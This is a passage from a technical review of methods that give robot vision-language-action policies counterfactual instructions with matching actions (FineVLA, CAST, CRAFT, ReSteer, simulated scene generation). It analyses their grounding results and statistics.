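In one experiment in the longer version, the policy generated text before acting and used it to choose its actions. This did not help on tasks with clear immediate goals. In DeMiAn's development trials, by contrast, the policy scored 50.4% with the instructor's captions and 44.3% without them. That difference is only about 1.6 standard errors, and the two studies used different kinds of text, so the results may not actually conflict.

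### FineVLA and the details of execution

FineVLA (Hu et al.) provides the best evidence that detailed captions can improve grounding. Its labels cover ten aspects of a recording, including the order of actions, the arm used, the target object, the approach direction, the contact region, the motion path and any recovery from failure. A VLM drafts the descriptions, and people check them against the video. The average label grew from 9.3 to 96.8 words.

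Hu and colleagues also chose which recordings to label. Within each task, they grouped recordings with similar motions and kept representatives of each group, which reduced 972,247 trajectories to 47,159. This selection suits detailed labels because it favors different ways of doing the same task over near-copies.

The real-robot test used pairs of tasks that start from nearly the same scene but differ in one detail of the instruction. The robot might have to pick up the red pan or the blue one, or approach an object from above or from the side. Each variant had ten trials, scored from 0 to 100 with partial credit for completed stages.

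| Detail in the instruction | Original labels only | Equal mix | Detailed labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object color | 22 | 40 | 25 |
| Object pose (standing or lying) | 24 | 47 | 41 |
| Direction of approach | 60 | 78 | 70 |
| Direction of rotation | 76 | 86 | 80 |
| Which arm to use | 60 | 64 | 60 |
| Left arm with right bowl, a new combination | 0 | 10 | 0 |

These scores are hard to interpret individually. Hu and colleagues give no error bars, and with 20 trials for a pair, the standard error of a difference could be as high as 16 points. The 50% ceiling for two instructions also doesn't apply, because the scores include partial credit. A policy that always rotates a cup clockwise may still get points for grasping it when the instruction is to rotate it counterclockwise.

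The rate of instruction violations is more informative. It fell from 34% with the original labels to 12% with the equal mix. Even if these percentages cover only 50 trials per policy, the drop is about 2.7 standard errors. Task scores also rose, so the robot probably didn't violate fewer instructions just by failing earlier. This is good evidence that grounding improved, including for details of how to perform a task.

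The information argument also predicts this. The robot's final training set had 50 demonstrations of each of 12 tasks, which matches two general tasks plus both variants of five pairs. If that is the breakdown, the policies were trained on both behaviors in nearly the same scene, and the detailed labels distinguished them. According to Hu and colleagues, the original labels did not specify color, pose or approach, and these details had the largest gains.

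The policies that Hu and colleagues compare differ in more than language, though the paper says otherwise. Their larger training mixture has 84,067 trajectories with original labels and 5,872 with detailed ones, so changing the proportion of detailed labels also changes how often the policy trains on each recording. Some of the improvement could come from the more varied selection of motions.

The same problem affects their simulated results. On the easier half of RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots, success was 71.8% with original labels, 78.3% with detailed labels alone and 86.8% with an equal mix of the two. The equal mix also did best on the real robot. Hu and colleagues attribute this to short instructions preserving the overall goal while long ones specify how to reach it. Training only on descriptions of nearly 100 words may also leave a policy less familiar with the short commands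 people usually give. The RoboTwin scores also measure only task success, not grounding.

For the task in the last row of the table, the training demonstrations included using the left arm and placing objects in the right bowl, but never both together. The best policy scored 10 out of 100, and Hu and colleagues report that it still failed to connect the chosen arm with the new destination. More detailed descriptions of the existing recordings could not supply that combination, and the same limit applies to the VLM-written hindsight labels in CAST.

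## Counterfactual relabeling with synthesized actions

Suppose a wheeled robot drives down a corridor that ends in two exits, and it takes the left one in every recording. As with the mug-only recordings, no description can add the missing behavior. Changing the label to "take the right exit" while keeping the recorded left turn would teach the policy to turn left when told to go right.

A counterfactual instruction needs an action that carries it out. CAST (Counterfactual Augmentation with Synthetic Trajectories) gets this action from a second, simpler policy that follows only commands such as "turn right".

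### Where the action has to change

The action has to change only from the point where the two tasks diverge. Driving straight down the corridor is correct for both exits, so those frames can be paired with either instruction without changing the recorded actions. CAST (Glossop and colleagues) relies on this when it keeps a recording up to a fork and attaches a new ending. Since the action before the fork is the same under both instructions, only the fork adds information about how the action depends on the instruction.

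Developers of self-driving models have arrived at the same rule. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SimLingo*, warn that labeling an expert's drive with instructions afterward encourages the vision shortcut, so they simulate several futures for the same moment and give each its own instruction. *Commit2Drive* (2026) trains a planner on the expert's trajectory when the decision matches the expert's, and on a counterfactual execution in the same scene when it doesn't. For robot arms, *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) takes the new action from a demonstration of the required skill. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* also trains on its changed scenes, pairing each demonstration with one in which the same instruction requires a different action.

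### How CAST writes a new ending

For navigation, Glossop and colleagues started from GNM, a collection of indoor and outdoor recordings from several kinds of robots. The recordings have no language labels, so CAST first has to create them.

1. **Split the trajectory.** A script cuts each recording where the robot's heading changes sharply. It gives each piece one of six simple commands: turn left, turn right, adjust left, adjust right, go forward or stop. The boundaries between pieces are the decision points.
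2. **Describe what happened.** Gemini 2.5 Pro looks at a sample of the images and writes several instructions that could have produced the trajectory. It then receives the list of simple commands and removes instructions that contradict it. The remaining instructions are hindsight labels.
3. **Propose alternatives.** Gemini receives the images from the decision points, the simple commands and the hindsight labels. It notes which objects and structures are nearby and proposes other short tasks. For each one it names the decision point, the new instruction and the simple command that would carry it out.
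4. **Produce the action.** The atomic policy, a small network trained on images and the six commands, receives the image at the decision point and the new command. It outputs an action chunk of eight movements.
5. **Attach the ending.** The chunk replaces the rest of the recording. The new instruction applies to the recorded beginning as well as to the new ending.

The prompt given to Gemini includes an example in which the robot moves forward twice and then turns left, following the instruction "Move towards the door on the left". In the alternative, the robot turns right after the second forward movement, and the instruction becomes "Move away from the door on the left".

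The policy trained on this data also predicts movements in chunks. A chunk that starts at the fork contains only new movements, while one that starts three steps earlier contains three recorded movements followed by five new ones. No training chunk can start after the fork, because there are no images of what the robot would have seen along the new path.

Gemini generated 320,000 hindsight labels for 65,000 trajectories, and filtering left 65,000 labels on 16,000 trajectories. CAST added 86,000 counterfactual chunks, or about five per remaining trajectory. Glossop and colleagues then fine-tuned PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter VLM, on the combined data and called the result CounterfactualVLA.

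### Why simple commands are easier to follow

In principle, the atomic policy could have the same problem as any other policy. If every recording in a corridor turns left, the command "turn left" adds no information there.

The network's task is easier because it has only six commands to learn, and a script assigned them based on the robot's recorded motion. "Turn right" therefore always goes with a right turn, whatever the surroundings. The network can learn this as a general rule and apply it in a corridor where the robot never turned right. A sentence such as "move along the white wall" is much rarer, and the correct motion depends on where the wall is.

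The recordings from the corridor contain no right turn, so the method assumes that the network can generalize from right turns in other scenes. The atomic policy must also use the image to turn into the doorway rather than the wall beside it. It learns this from recordings of real robots avoiding obstacles.

### A lower bound on the information

Glossop and colleagues justify CAST with a lower bound on I(a; l | o). The script computes c, the simple command that describes an action, from the action a itself. Once a is known, the instruction l therefore gives no further information about c, so I(c; l | a, o) = 0.

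The bound follows from splitting the joint information I(a, c; l | o) in two ways. Taking the action first gives

I(a, c; l | o) = I(a; l | o) + I(c; l | a, o) = I(a; l | o)

Taking the command first gives

I(a, c; l | o) = I(c; l | o) + I(a; l | c, o) ≥ I(c; l | o)

The inequality holds because mutual information is never negative. Both lines describe the same quantity, so

I(a; l | o) ≥ I(c; l | o) = H(c | o) − H(c | l, o)

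H(c | o) measures how varied the simple commands are at a given view, and CAST raises it by adding endings with different commands. H(c | l, o) is the remaining uncertainty about the command once the instruction is also known. CAST is meant to keep this low by giving each new instruction a single command.

At the fork in the corridor, the only commands are "turn left" and "turn right". The table shows the bound for different training sets.

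| Training examples at the fork | H(c \| o) | H(c \| l, o) | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All turn left, with any labels that say so | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| All turn left, but half the labels say "take the right exit" | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Half turn left and half turn right, and each label names the exit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Four turn left for every one that turns right, and each label names the exit | 0.72 bits | 0 bits | 0.72 bits |
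| Half turn left and half turn right, and every label is "leave the corridor" | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The second row is the false relabeling from the start of this section, which adds a new sentence but no new command.

The simple command also limits the information from above, which Glossop and colleagues do not discuss. The atomic policy never receives the sentence. It receives only the image and the command that Gemini chose, which can be written c′. Once c′ is known, the sentence can't tell anyone more about a synthesized action, so within the synthesized endings

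I(a; l | o) ≤ I(c′; l | o)

If Gemini proposes both "turn right toward the orange table" and "turn right along the wall" at the same fork, the atomic policy samples both movements from the same distribution, because both instructions use the command "turn right". These samples therefore don't teach the policy being trained to distinguish the two instructions at that fork. With six commands, each synthesized ending can carry at most log₂ 6 (about 2.58) bits of information about its instruction, however detailed the language.

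The details can still matter across forks. If the orange table is on the right in one image and on the left in another, a policy has to find the table to choose which way to turn. Training on CAST's data therefore encourages a policy to connect words with objects, but only as far as this helps it choose among six motions.

### The control experiment

To test whether counterfactual labels help, Glossop and colleagues trained the same network on the hindsight labels alone, a baseline they call the standard VLA. It navigated competently but largely ignored language and tended toward generic behavior, although its labels were varied. This fits a remark on the project page for CAST (*Counterfactual Labels Improve Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models*) that policies often learn to ignore language even when they train on diverse instructions.

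A small wheeled robot with one camera then attempted 27 instructions, five times each, in an office hallway, a common area with a kitchen, and a public park. The instructions fall into three groups of nine:

- **Object navigation** requires the robot to come within half a meter of a named object.
- **Continuous navigation** requires it to keep following something, as in "move along the benches".
- **Referential navigation** requires it to move relative to a landmark, as in "move to the left of the chair".

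Glossop and colleagues report that adding counterfactuals raised success by 27 points, roughly doubling it, but the individual results in their paper give a difference of 33 points.

| Policy | Object | Continuous | Referential | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VLA | 7 of 45 | 2 of 45 | 14 of 45 | 23 of 135 (17%) |
| CounterfactualVLA | 24 of 45 | 27 of 45 | 17 of 45 | 68 of 135 (50%) |
| Atomic policy, with a VLM choosing commands | 7 of 45 | 8 of 45 | 11 of 45 | 26 of 135 (19%) |
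| Smaller network, trained with CAST | 18 of 45 | 8 of 45 | 18 of 45 | 44 of 135 (33%) |

CounterfactualVLA did better than the standard VLA on 23 of the 27 instructions and worse on the other four. With each instruction counted as one measurement, the average gain is 33 points, with a standard error of 8. This is strong evidence that the CAST data improved navigation on these instructions.

CounterfactualVLA succeeded at "move along the white wall" four times out of five and the standard VLA never did, but this difference may not reflect better instruction grounding. Most of CAST's endings depart from what the robot originally did, so training on them may make a policy more likely to leave the middle of a hallway whatever the instruction, which could help it pass this test.

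The object results are good evidence of grounding, at least indoors. Glossop and colleagues placed the objects on opposite sides of the robot's starting position. If each scene contained at least two of the named objects, a policy that ignored its instruction could reach the correct object in at most half of the trials. CounterfactualVLA did so in 21 of 30 indoor trials, and a policy choosing between two objects at random would do at least that well only about 2% of the time. Outdoors, it reached the correct object in 3 of 15 trials.

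The instructions also include four left-right pairs, which come close to a same-scene test. Their results are less encouraging.

| Pair of instructions | Standard VLA: left, right | CounterfactualVLA: left, right |
|---|---|---|
| Move along the glass wall on the left or right | 0 of 5, 0 of 5 | 4 of 5, 2 of 5 |
| Move to the left or right of the chair | 1 of 5, 0 of 5 | 3 of 5, 2 of 5 |
| Move to the left or right of the pole | 0 of 5, 1 of 5 | 4 of 5, 2 of 5 |
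| Move to the left or right of the pillar | 5 of 5, 5 of 5 | 1 of 5, 1 of 5 |

CounterfactualVLA succeeded in 19 of these 40 trials, which isn't enough to tell whether it distinguishes left from right. If the robot starts from the same place for both instructions in a pair, a policy that ignores the instructions can succeed in up to half of the trials. A policy that does distinguish left from right could still fail by hitting something.

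The pillar results, which account for 10 of the standard VLA's 23 successes, are odd because a policy that ignores language can't succeed on both instructions every time from the same starting position. Either the standard VLA followed its instruction in this scene, or something about the setup, such as a different starting position, revealed which way to go. Glossop and colleagues say that collision avoidance can sometimes make up for ignoring the instruction, but that would not explain success in both directions from one position.

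### Robot arms, with and without distractors

For manipulation, Glossop and colleagues used 60,000 trajectories from the Bridge dataset, which already have task labels such as "put the corn in the pot". If the scene also contains a plate, Gemini might propose "put the corn on the plate". The pipeline generated 500,000 counterfactual instructions with matching actions.

Each policy attempted six tasks on a real robot arm. It had ten trials per task with only the objects that task needed, then ten more with distractor objects present.

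| Task | Standard VLA, no distractors | CounterfactualVLA, no distractors | Standard VLA, distractors | CounterfactualVLA, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the mushroom | 8 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Reach for the carrot | 8 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Pick up the frog | 3 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Put the mushroom in the pot | 8 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Put the mushroom on the cloth | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Put the mushroom on the plate | 3 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
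| Total of 60 | 32 | 35 | 19 | 32 |

Without distractors, the two policies did about equally well. With distractors, CounterfactualVLA did clearly better, as expected from the information argument. The paper reports a gain of 27 points with distractors, based on a total of 35 for CounterfactualVLA, but the six rows add up to 32, which makes the gain 22 points.

That is about 2.5 standard errors if all trials are independent. However, 8 of the 13 additional successes come from the pot task, and CounterfactualVLA did worse on the plate task. The evidence that the benefit depends on distractors is weaker still. The gain was 5 points without them and 22 with them, a difference of only about 1.3 standard errors.

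The three mushroom-placing tasks are the most revealing. With distractors, the standard VLA succeeded 0 times with the pot, 0 times with the cloth and 8 times with the plate. A policy that always puts the mushroom on the plate, whatever the instruction, would get such scores. Glossop and colleagues describe a slightly different behavior, in which the policy often wavers between two plausible targets. CounterfactualVLA succeeded with all three destinations, which is hard to do without using the instruction if all three were on the table each time.

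### New sentences, new actions or a better teacher

Counterfactual data adds new sentences and new actions together. For manipulation, the actions come from a policy that can already follow detailed commands, so the improvement could come partly from distillation, in which one network learns to copy another.

CAST's counterfactual actions for manipulation come from a Steerable Policy. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained this kind of VLA in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* to follow commands at several levels of detail. A command can name a whole task, a subtask ("reach for the carrot"), a motion ("move left") or the pixel position of an object to grasp. An automatic pipeline expanded Bridge's 38,000 task labels into nearly 2 million commands, all of which describe what the robot did, so the policy was itself trained with hindsight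 relabeling.

Hindsight labels can't add a recording in which the corn goes on the plate, but a policy trained on enough short steps may learn to reach for plates in general. For instance, when told to "move left", the Steerable Policy usually moved toward an object on the left instead of moving through empty space. Its developers took this as a sign that the policy stays close to sensible behavior, which a source of counterfactual actions needs to do.

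When a person watched the robot and chose the commands freely, the Steerable Policy succeeded on nearly 100% of tasks. CAST's actions are probably worse, because no person chooses the commands and a separate model turns each counterfactual task into a subtask such as "move the corn to the plate". In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, subtask commands were reliable for familiar steps but were never the most effective kind.

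The teacher has 7 billion parameters and the student has 3 billion. If the teacher can already distinguish the pot from the plate, the student may improve mainly by copying it. The student's grounding would still have improved, but other developers would need their own steerable policy to repeat the result. Glossop and colleagues do not report how well the teacher performs on the six test tasks, so readers can't tell how much of the teacher's ability the student copied.

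Simple distillation is a less likely explanation for the navigation results. The atomic policy accepts only six commands and was trained on the same collection of recordings as the student. Glossop and colleagues also tested it with a VLM choosing a command at each step to carry out the user's instruction. This combination succeeded in 19% of trials, compared with 50% for CounterfactualVLA.

The student may have surpassed its teacher because relabeling is easier for a VLM than controlling a robot. During relabeling, Gemini sees images from the whole trajectory and can propose any task that fits the scene. At test time, the VLM has to carry out a given instruction from the current image, and each wrong command leaves the robot in a worse position. The VLM tested was also an older Gemini model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on the counterfactuals.

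The smaller network has no pretrained VLM, but when trained on CAST's data it succeeded in 33% of trials, nearly twice the rate of the standard VLA. It even scored slightly higher than CounterfactualVLA on referential instructions (18 of 45, compared with 17), although the paper says that CounterfactualVLA was better on all tasks. On these tests, the training data seems to have mattered at least as much as pretraining on images and text.

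None of the reported ablations separates the new sentences from the new actions. These comparisons would help:

- **Shuffled instructions.** Keep all the counterfactual endings, but shuffle their instructions among the endings at each fork. The policy would see the same words and the same motions without the correct match between them. Any gain that survived would come from more varied motion and not from grounding.
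- **Simple commands as labels.** Keep the endings, but label each one "turn right" or "go forward" instead of with Gemini's sentence. If this policy did as well on the 27 instructions, the detailed sentences would be unnecessary.
- **Teacher actions for the original tasks.** Have the Steerable Policy generate the same number of actions for Bridge's existing labels. If the student improved as much as with counterfactual tasks, the likely cause would be distillation.

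Renz and colleagues compute the alternative trajectories with a simple physical model of a car instead of a learned teacher, while the other vehicles replay their recorded paths. Their model, SimLingo, predicted a suitable trajectory for 73% of test instructions, compared with about 25% for a version trained only on the simulator's navigation commands. (The paper's text gives 28% for the baseline, but the baseline's five category scores average 24.5%.) So counterfactual actions can help even without a steerable policy to copy. But the baseline had never trained on most of these kinds of instruction, so this comparison also doesn't separate the effect of new sentences from the effect of new actions.

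SimLingo's success also carried over poorly to the paired driving test in *Language2Drive*. SimLingo completed both instructions in 1.04% of pairs in the CARLA driving simulator and in 1 of 30 pairs in reconstructed real scenes. Under looser criteria for the CARLA tasks, it completed both in 36% of pairs, the highest rate of any system tested. SimLingo may often have started the right maneuver without finishing it to the required standard.

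### No images of the road not taken

CAST adds new actions but no new observations. In the corridor, the training data includes the view from the fork and the first few movements toward the right exit, but not what the camera would see halfway through the turn. Once the robot gets there, the policy has to rely on recordings of other doors and corridors.

Glossop and colleagues found that a short chunk of actions in the right direction was often enough, and the navigation results support this. They expect counterfactual images to help further, but generated images would have to match real ones, and errors would build up over a generated video. The action chunks can also be wrong. Human judges accepted about 70% of the counterfactual labels, and a common fault was an ending that would probably have led to a collision.

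On six hallway tasks, CounterfactualVLA succeeded in 63% of trials both in the morning and at night. When a person walked in front of the robot, success fell to 37% in the morning and 43% at night. The robot often avoided the person but then failed to resume its task. Glossop and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the missing counterfactual observations or the policy's slow reaction time, since it runs only four times a second. They did not test the standard VLA with a moving person, so it is unclear whether this weakness is related to CAST.

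## Other ways to give a counterfactual instruction a correct action

CAST takes the missing action from a second policy, which requires training and can produce poor actions. The action can also come from a demonstration of the same skill in another scene, from two recorded trajectories joined together, from a new demonstration in the original scene, or from a simulator that generates scenes and demonstrations together. Most of these sources also provide the images the robot would see along the new path, which CAST lacks.

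| Source of the action | What it requires | Images along the new path |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of the same skill in another scene | Demonstrations of every skill, always in the same order | No |
| Two joined trajectories | Demonstrations of both tasks in the same scene, and a robot or simulator to run the join | Yes |
| New demonstration | Access to the scene, and a person or script to perform each task | Yes |
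| Generated simulation | 3D models, a physics simulator and a scripted expert | Yes, but simulated |

### Borrowing a skill from another demonstration

Suppose a table holds four cubes and four plates in the same four colors, and every demonstration puts a cube on the plate of its own color. No demonstration puts the blue cube on the green plate, but in some the robot picks up the blue cube, and in others it places the green cube on the green plate.

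In the opening view, any of the four cubes could come next, so the instruction provides 2 bits of information. Once the gripper holds the blue cube, the destination is always the blue plate, so the instruction provides no information. A policy trained on this data would probably pick up the right cube and carry it to the wrong plate. *Same Scene, Different Task* gives an example of a real robot doing this while running an ordinarily fine-tuned π0.5.

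The same weakness appears even in LIBERO-Goal. Four released VLAs averaged 89% to 97% success on its original pick-and-place tasks, but only 2% to 51% on five new combinations of the same objects and destinations. π0.5 did best, but in 38% of trials it instead completed a familiar task with the object named in the instruction. For instance, when told to put the wine bottle on the stove, it put the bottle on the rack.

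Their method, CRAFT (Counterfactual Skill-Representation Alignment for Fine-Tuning), uses recordings of the required skill from other scenes. It can't copy the recorded motion directly, because the red cube may be in a different place there. CRAFT therefore divides what the action expert receives into two parts. The skill representation is computed from the image and the instruction, and should encode the step that is required now. The state representation is computed from the image alone. Training on a counterfactual instruction then works as follows:

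1. Take an image in which the gripper is heading for the blue cube, and change the instruction to "pick the red cube and place it on the green plate".
2. Compute the skill representation from this image and the new instruction.
3. Find a recording in which the robot picks up the red cube, and compute the state representation from its image.
4. Give both representations to the action expert, and train the network to reproduce the motion in that second recording.

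The motion matches the image that produced the state representation, so training never pairs an image of one layout with a motion meant for another. Training has to improve the skill representation so that it means "pick the red cube" even though the robot in the first image was heading for the blue one.

### CRAFT's three losses

Write f(s, z) for the motion that the action expert predicts from state representation s and skill representation z, and u for the correct output. (The policies use flow matching, so the real prediction is a step that removes noise from an action.) The first loss is ordinary behavior cloning on recording i:

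L_demo = ‖f(sᵢ, zᵢ) − uᵢ‖²

The second loss makes skill representations interchangeable between recordings of the same skill. It replaces zᵢ with the skill representation from another recording and measures the prediction error e, scaled for the size of the motion. One replacement comes from the same skill and three come from the same operation on other objects:

L_skill = −log[ exp(−e_same/0.1) / (exp(−e_same/0.1) + Σ exp(−e_other/0.1)) ]

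If all four errors are equal, the fraction is 0.25. If the error is 0.1 for the same skill and 0.4 for each of the others, the fraction is 0.87 and the loss is much lower.

The third loss covers the counterfactual instructions, and it has two terms:

L_cf = ‖f(sᵣ, z_change) − uᵣ‖² + ‖f(sᵢ, z_keep) − uᵢ‖²

The first term is the red-cube procedure above, with r as the borrowed recording. The second term covers instructions that change only a later step. If the robot is heading for the blue cube and the new instruction changes only the plate, the recorded motion is still correct. The action expert's weights stay fixed for this loss, so training can't reduce the error by changing how the expert uses the representations.

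The total loss is L_demo + 0.03 L_skill + L_cf. Both terms of L_cf were necessary. With L_demo and L_skill in place, adding only the second term left π0.5's success rate on new combinations at 0.4%, adding only the first raised it to 14.7%, and adding both raised it to 84.2%. A possible reason is that without the second term, every mixed-color instruction in training tells the robot to abandon its current target, so the policy might set off for the right cube and then turn away from it.

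### CRAFT's results and assumptions

The researchers tested 12 undemonstrated cube-and-plate combinations and a longer, two-color task in which the robot presses a button after placing the cube. Each demonstration of the longer task was all red or all blue, which left six combinations undemonstrated. The table gives success rates on the undemonstrated combinations.

| Policy and task | Full fine-tuning | Best other method tested | CRAFT |
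|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, pick and place | 8.4% | 66.5% | 84.2% |
| π0, pick and place | 2.8% | 12.7% | 64.3% |
| GR00T N1.7, pick and place | 1.1% | 13.1% | 72.1% |
| π0.5, pick, place and press | 0.7% | 21.8% | 62.6% |
| π0, pick, place and press | 0.3% | 1.5% | 40.7% |
| GR00T N1.7, pick, place and press | 1.1% | 2.1% | 31.9% |

The opening view does not reveal the requested combination, so a policy that ignored its instruction could average at most 1/12, or 8.3%, on the shorter task. CRAFT's scores are therefore strong evidence of grounding. The scores are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the best of several training checkpoints using the same trials they reported. However, they did this for every method, and the differences between methods are much too large for checkpoint selection to explain.

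On a real robot with 20 demonstrations of each same-color task, π0.5 with CRAFT succeeded in 43 of 60 trials on new combinations, compared with 9 of 60 with ordinary fine-tuning. Both versions succeeded in 19 of 20 trials on the demonstrated combinations.

GR00T's 31.9% on the longer task came mostly from two of the six combinations, red-blue-blue and blue-red-red. In both, the plate and the button have the same color, as they do in every demonstration. GR00T may have learned to handle a cube and plate of different colors, but not a plate and button of different colors.

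CRAFT needs no new robot data, but it changes the network as well as the training data. A VLM also has to mark where each step begins in every demonstration. The method assumes that the operations always come in the same order and that the demonstrations include every skill. It cannot supply an action for picking up the bowl in the mug-only dataset, because no recording shows the robot doing so.

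It also assumes that a later step never affects how the robot should perform the current one. That holds for cubes and plates, but a person may grip a bottle differently depending on whether it is going upright onto a shelf or sideways into a rack.

### Joining two trajectories

Another option is to produce a complete demonstration of the new combination. *Unleashing More Actions via Action Compositional Training for VLA Models* (2026) synthesizes such demonstrations from existing data. Training on them raised π0.5's success rate from 35.5% to 88.2% on new combinations based on LIBERO-Spatial, and from 46.6% to 95.6% on those based on LIBERO-Goal.

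*ReSteer* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also joins trajectories, but to let a person change the instruction while the robot is already moving, for example from closing an oven to putting a bowl in the sink. Ordinary datasets contain little to teach this. In a test of policy features from a single scene, a simple classifier could not identify the task before the grasp but identified it almost perfectly afterward, because the image then makes the instruction redundant.

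Three VLAs each succeeded over 90% of the time on LIBERO-Goal when they started a task normally. In tests that switched to each of the other nine tasks partway through a run, π0.5 succeeded 40% of the time, MolmoAct 30% and OpenVLA-OFT 25%. Some of these failures may be due to limited motor skill, since a robot already holding a bottle has to put it down before it can fetch a bowl.

To create training data for a switch from task A to task B, ReSteer does the following:

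1. It divides each demonstration into three stages (before the grasp, carrying and placing), using measurements such as the gripper's opening and its distance from the object.
2. It picks a moment in task A and finds a moment at the same stage of a task B demonstration that the arm can reach by a short path.
3. The robot moves in a straight line from the first position to the second, then continues with task B under B's instruction. ReSteer keeps the run if it succeeds.

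The dataset now has two correct actions for the same view, one for each instruction, which raises I(a; l | o) in the middle of the task. Because the robot or simulator carries out the motion, the new trajectory also includes real observations.

Chen and colleagues estimate the same quantity from the policy's outputs to decide where to add data. They sample actions under different instructions in a fixed state and look for states where the instruction makes little difference to the action. Across the models they tested, this estimate correlated with success after a switch (correlation 0.74). They warn that the estimate can also be high for a policy that takes a different wrong action for each instruction.

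On LIBERO-Goal, the joined trajectories raised success after a switch by 8.8 points. Further training on the policy's own successful switches brought the gain to 10 or 11 points (the paper gives both figures). Chen and colleagues also trained a CAST-style version on only the opening movements of the same joined trajectories. It did better than the original policy but worse than the full method, and they attribute the shortfall to the missing remainder of each trajectory.

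Gains were larger on the real robot, but only before the grasp. The robot worked in a kitchen scene with four tasks, and the table gives success rates after a switch.

| Stage at the switch | Number of switches tested | π0.5, ordinary fine-tuning | π0.5 with joined trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the grasp | 3 | 20% | 93% |
| Carrying | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Placing | 1 | 60% | 60% |

The paper reports an overall rise from 33% to 73%, but its five individual results average a rise from 40% to 84%. Each result is a multiple of 20%, which suggests only five trials per switch.

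The main limit is that both tasks need demonstrations in the same scene with compatible object positions. Joining can teach a robot to switch between fetching a mug and fetching a bowl, but only if someone has recorded it fetching each. The three stages also suit picking and placing better than wiping or pouring, and a straight line between two arm positions may pass through an obstacle.

The number of ordered pairs grows quickly too. Ten tasks have 90, and testing each at 20 moments with ten repeats takes 18,000 runs.

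### Recording the other task

The most direct way to get a correct action for a counterfactual instruction is to record a new demonstration of that task in the same scene. Hou and Zhao did this for 16 of their 59 new LIBERO tasks, using a script that moved the simulated gripper through a series of set points to produce about 150 demonstrations per task. No existing recording received a new instruction, although some accounts describe this as relabeling.

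They then fine-tuned π0.5 on different mixtures and tested it on new tasks from its own training data. The starting model had already trained on the 40 ordinary LIBERO tasks.

| Training tasks | New tasks tested | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new | 1 | 3.75% | 90.0% |
| 5 new and 1 ordinary | 5 | 0% | 28.0% |
| 5 new and 40 ordinary | 5 | 0% | 4.0% |
| 16 new | 16 | 26.2% | 6.2% |
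| 16 new and 40 ordinary | 16 | 26.2% | 27.5% |

The rise to 90% shows that the robot can perform the new motion, but it isn't evidence of grounding. Hou and Zhao themselves attribute the result to memorization.

The 28% is weak evidence of grounding. If the five tasks start from the same scene, a policy that ignores language could average up to 20%. With ten trials per task, 28% is only about 1.4 standard errors above that.

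Hou and Zhao call the fall from 28% to 4% dilution. In most of the ordinary tasks, the scene identifies the task, so adding them makes a vision-only solution more accurate on average. But both runs lasted 200,000 training steps, while the dataset grew from 300 demonstrations to about 2,000. If training sampled evenly, each of the 300 new demonstrations came up about a seventh as often. A stronger shortcut, too little practice on the new tasks, or both could have caused the drop. Repeating the new demonstrations more often would help separate these causes, and it would be the obvious remedy to try first.

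On all 59 new tasks, the gains nearly disappeared. The original model succeeded in 21.4% of trials, the model trained on 45 tasks in 22.8%, and the one trained on 56 tasks in 20.4%. Success on the ordinary tasks fell from 93.8% for the original model to 89.5% for the 45-task model and 85.5% for the 56-task model.

Hou and Zhao interpret these results as a fundamental limitation of current VLAs. That is hard to reconcile with their own measurement that π0.5 succeeds in 97% of trials on LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene. The 6.2% is the most puzzling result because that policy was trained on about 2,400 demonstrations of the test tasks. Its failure may indicate a problem with the scripted demonstrations or the training setup, which updated only a small set of added weights on a single GPU.

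### Generating the scene and the demonstrations together

Simulation removes the need to return to a recorded scene. RoboTwin-IF, the pipeline in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, generates simulated scenes in which several goals are possible from exactly the same starting state. Two goals form a pair if they differ in a single factor, such as the object's color, its position, the destination or the arm to use. For example, a two-armed robot might be told to lift the white shoe or the brown shoe in one scene, and to put a toy car between a package and a phone stand or to the right of both in another.

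To avoid impossible or ambiguous tasks, the pipeline starts from the conditions that a whole scene must meet:

1. **Check the objects.** People review the descriptions of the 3D models, and simulated trials establish which ones the robot can grasp, press or stack.
2. **Choose a combination.** A solver picks all the objects in a scene together, so that, for instance, only one fits the description and the required arm can grasp it.
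3. **Fix the layout.** The pipeline places the objects once and uses that layout for every goal. A motion planner confirms that the robot can reach and lift what each goal requires.
4. **Write and compare the goals.** Each goal gets an instruction from a template and a program that checks for success. The pipeline keeps a pair only if the goals differ in one factor.
5. **Perform each task.** A scripted expert tries it with three random seeds. At least two runs must achieve the instructed goal and none of the scene's other goals, without disturbing unrelated objects.

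The last step matters because a robot that knocks over many objects might satisfy several goals at once. About a third of the 208,155 candidate tasks passed, which gave 203,148 demonstrations, or 469 hours of robot motion. However, each task passes or fails individually, so a scene can lose one goal of a pair, which removes the contrast the pipeline was built to create.

Training on these demonstrations raised the success rate of OpenWAM, a world-action model, from 11% to 48% in scenes held out of training. This increase alone doesn't show that the model followed its instructions, because most of the test scenes offered a choice between two objects, and a policy that grasped reliably but ignored language could have scored around 50%.

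Measurements inside the network give better evidence. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell whether the instruction named an object, using the network's features at that object's location in the image. Average accuracy rose from 51.5%, close to chance, to 77.5%. The trained model had therefore begun to connect the instruction with the right part of the image, and it tended to succeed more often on instructions for which this connection was clearer.

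The pipeline needs detailed 3D models and a script that can perform every task, which limits it to short actions with rigid or simply jointed objects. The templated instructions can be awkward, as in "the farthest to the robot phone". The demonstrations also don't fill gaps in an existing real-world dataset, because they come from different scenes.

### Doing without the missing action

Partly because of these drawbacks, *Beyond Linear Decodability* also proposes linear decodability supervision, which uses counterfactual instructions without new actions. It pairs a recorded image with an alternative instruction and marks the region containing the named object or destination. During training, small added classifiers predict this region from the model's visual features. The motion loss still uses only the original recordings.

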